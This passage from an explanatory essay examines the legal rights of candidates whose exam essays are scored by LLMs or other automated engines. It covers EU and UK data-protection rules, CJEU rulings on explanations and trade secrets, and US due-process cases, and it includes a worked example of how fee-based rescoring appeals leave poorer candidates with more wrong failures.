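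A testing company could also rely on one of the exceptions. ETS, for example, makes its bulletin a binding contract with the candidate. But machine scoring is hard to justify as necessary for a contract if people can do the same work, as they do when PTE candidates request a rescore. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision, which would answer this objection if it became law. Consent, another exception, is also doubtful when someone needs a test for a visa and has few alternatives. School exams face a further difficulty because the GDPR's preamble states that solely automated decisions should not concern a child, although the preamble only guides interpretation and is not binding by itself.

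If Article 22 of the GDPR applies, a $160 charge for human intervention, refunded only if the score changes, would be difficult to defend. Article 12 makes these rights free to exercise unless a request is clearly unfounded or excessive.

The UK has relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in British law on 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by machine if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as details of health or religion, which candidates may reveal in an essay.

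Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". An examiner approving hundreds of machine scores without reading the essays would probably not count as meaningful involvement, but ministers can define by regulation what does. UK courts do not have to follow SCHUFA, because the CJEU decided it after Brexit. This matters less for GCSEs and A levels, since Ofqual does not allow AI as the sole marker.

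### Getting reasons for the score

Testing programmes offer feedback more readily than explanations of scores. ETS's *TOEFL iBT Frequently Asked Questions* says candidates can see comments on their grammar and use of language, along with sample high-scoring answers. These may help with the next attempt, but they don't explain why an answer got its score. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 8* entitles parents to a copy of most state tests their child has taken, and the state gives districts images of essays from the spring tests. A teacher can therefore compare an essay with the rubric, but still has to guess which features of the essay affected the engine's score.

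European law goes further. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too low. Information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested her credit was very good. According to the full judgment on BAILII, a free legal database, she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

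The words "actually applied" are hard to satisfy with prompted LLM scoring. A testing body can disclose the rubric and the prompt, but these show only what it asked the model to do. The model's explanation may not match how it reached the score.

The CJEU's suggestion is more promising because a testing body can carry it out. Suppose a candidate's essay got a 3, and when the board reruns it 20 times, 9 runs give a 4. The board then adds the missing reason for one recommendation, and 17 of 20 runs give a 4. The candidate learns that the missing reason mattered and that the original essay passes almost half the time, which is a good ground for challenging a failure that depended on one run. If correcting the spelling had the same effect, the engine would be penalising something the rubric may not cover.

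Dun & Bradstreet had claimed trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. A national law cannot exclude all trade secrets from disclosure in advance. A vendor's claim that its engine is confidential would therefore start this review but would not decide its outcome.

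### Seeing the validity evidence

The right to an explanation covers how a testing body used one person's data, but not a validation study, which requires other people's essays and scores. Pearson, for example, assures PTE candidates that the computer scores them only on what they say and not on their accent. Candidates can't check that from their own results, because they would need a comparison of machine and human scores for speakers with different first languages.

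The Austrian case shows how hard it is to get such data. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's score, so that the customer could check the company's account. The CJEU did not grant her that list. Under its ruling, the company must give protected data about other people to the authority or court, which decides what she may see.

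A test taker can still act indirectly, by complaining to a data protection authority. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully, fairly and accurately, and the authority can demand the information it needs to check. It could ask for error rates by group. In SCHUFA, the CJEU also held that a national law allowing automated decisions must require appropriate statistical methods, steps to minimise errors and protection against discrimination, but it did not specify how accurate a method has to be.

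Candidates can find some evidence without filing a complaint. For instance, ETS points universities to a technical manual for TOEFL. But a candidate needs some training in measurement to judge whether a manual like this supports a particular use of the scores.

### What American courts have required

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. A test taker might instead rely on the Constitution, which bars the government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. This rule applies to state agencies and public schools, but generally not to private testing companies.

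*Debra P. v. Turlington* concerned a literacy test that Florida students had to pass to receive a high-school diploma. In 1981 a federal appeals court held that students who had attended school and passed their courses had a protected interest in a diploma. The court said that denying them one because of a test on material their schools had not taught would be fundamentally unfair. It sent the case back for evidence on what schools had taught, and barred Florida from withholding diplomas because of the test until the 1982–83 school year. Florida then surveyed teachers and students, collected reports from school districts and visited schools. In 1984 the appeals court accepted this evidence and allowed Florida to use the test as a diploma requirement.

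The case helps a student whose diploma depends on an LLM's score, because it treats weak validity evidence as a constitutional problem. If the engine gives higher scores for length or fashionable phrasing, the student could argue that it is testing something the school never taught. But the ruling was about a test's content, so a court would have to extend it to scoring. The state could also respond with evidence that teachers cover the writing skills in the rubric, although this would show little about how the engine scores.

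*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017) more directly concerns a secret scoring method. Houston's school district used software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. The software company kept its method secret, and neither the teachers nor the district could check the calculations. Correcting one teacher's data would have meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which might have changed everyone else's scores.

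A federal judge ruled that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The judge resolved the conflict over trade secrets differently from the CJEU. The company could keep its secrets, but if secrecy made a fair process impossible, the district would have to stop using the scores for decisions about teachers' jobs. The parties settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

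Someone whose essay was scored by a hosted LLM can make a similar argument. Even with full access to the prompt, they may be unable to reproduce the score, and nobody can once the provider withdraws the model. Unlike Houston, however, a testing body can answer that a person could rescore the essay. The judge also rejected the teachers' separate claim that the scores were too inaccurate to use, since the Constitution required only a rational connection to the district's aims. The ruling therefore supports demanding a way to check a score, but offers little support for demanding strong validity evidence. As a trial court's decision, it also does not bind other courts.

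Licensing candidates face another obstacle in *Tyler v. Vickery* (1975), in which a federal appeals court held that the right to retake Georgia's bar exam gave failing candidates enough protection. That is reasonable if the new attempt gets a fresh judgement, but not if the same scoring engine repeats its error.

### Does a right to rescoring make up for thin evidence?

Letting candidates ask a person to check a score they doubt could justify launching a scoring engine on modest evidence, but only if enough of the wrongly scored candidates ask.

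Suppose an engine wrongly fails 2,000 candidates, half of them well off and half poor. A human rescore passes 80 per cent of those who deserve to pass. If 30 per cent of the well-off candidates request one and 5 per cent of the poor ones do, the results are these:

| | Well-off candidates | Poor candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly failed by the engine | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Request a rescore | 300 | 50 |
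| Corrected | 240 | 40 |
| Still wrongly failed | 760 | 960 |

The engine scores both groups alike, but after appeals the poor group has 26 per cent more wrong failures. The appeal request rates here are invented, but the fees make a gap plausible, and the Dallas principal doubted that low-income parents would risk even $50.

Rescoring also creates errors. Suppose 1,000 candidates challenge a failure and 300 of them deserve to pass. If one reader passes 80 per cent of the deserving candidates and 20 per cent of the others, 240 deserving and 140 undeserving candidates pass, so more than a third of the changes are wrong. A majority vote of three independent readers would pass about 269 deserving and 73 undeserving candidates, but would take three times as many readings.

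The Texas agency attributed changed scores to "the inherent variability in evaluating writing" in a letter quoted by The Dallas Morning News. If the agency is right, a student near the cut score may pass or fail depending on who rereads the essay.

The right to appeal lowers the threshold for using the scores, L / (L + G), and the size of the drop is a rough measure of the right's value. In the example, appeals correct 280 of the 2,000 wrong failures, or 14 per cent. If all the harm came from wrong failures, these corrections would lower an L-to-G ratio of 19 to about 16.3, and the threshold from 0.95 to 0.94. If the board automatically rescored every wrongly failed candidate, with the same 80 per cent success rate, the threshold would fall to 0.79.

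Both figures make rescoring look better than it is because they leave out the undeserving candidates who pass and the opportunities that others lose while they wait. But automatic rescoring protects far more people because it does not depend on complaints. When Texas began rescoring some essays automatically in December 2025, the Texas Education Agency also gave districts a report comparing the original and new scores, which they could see without filing a complaint.
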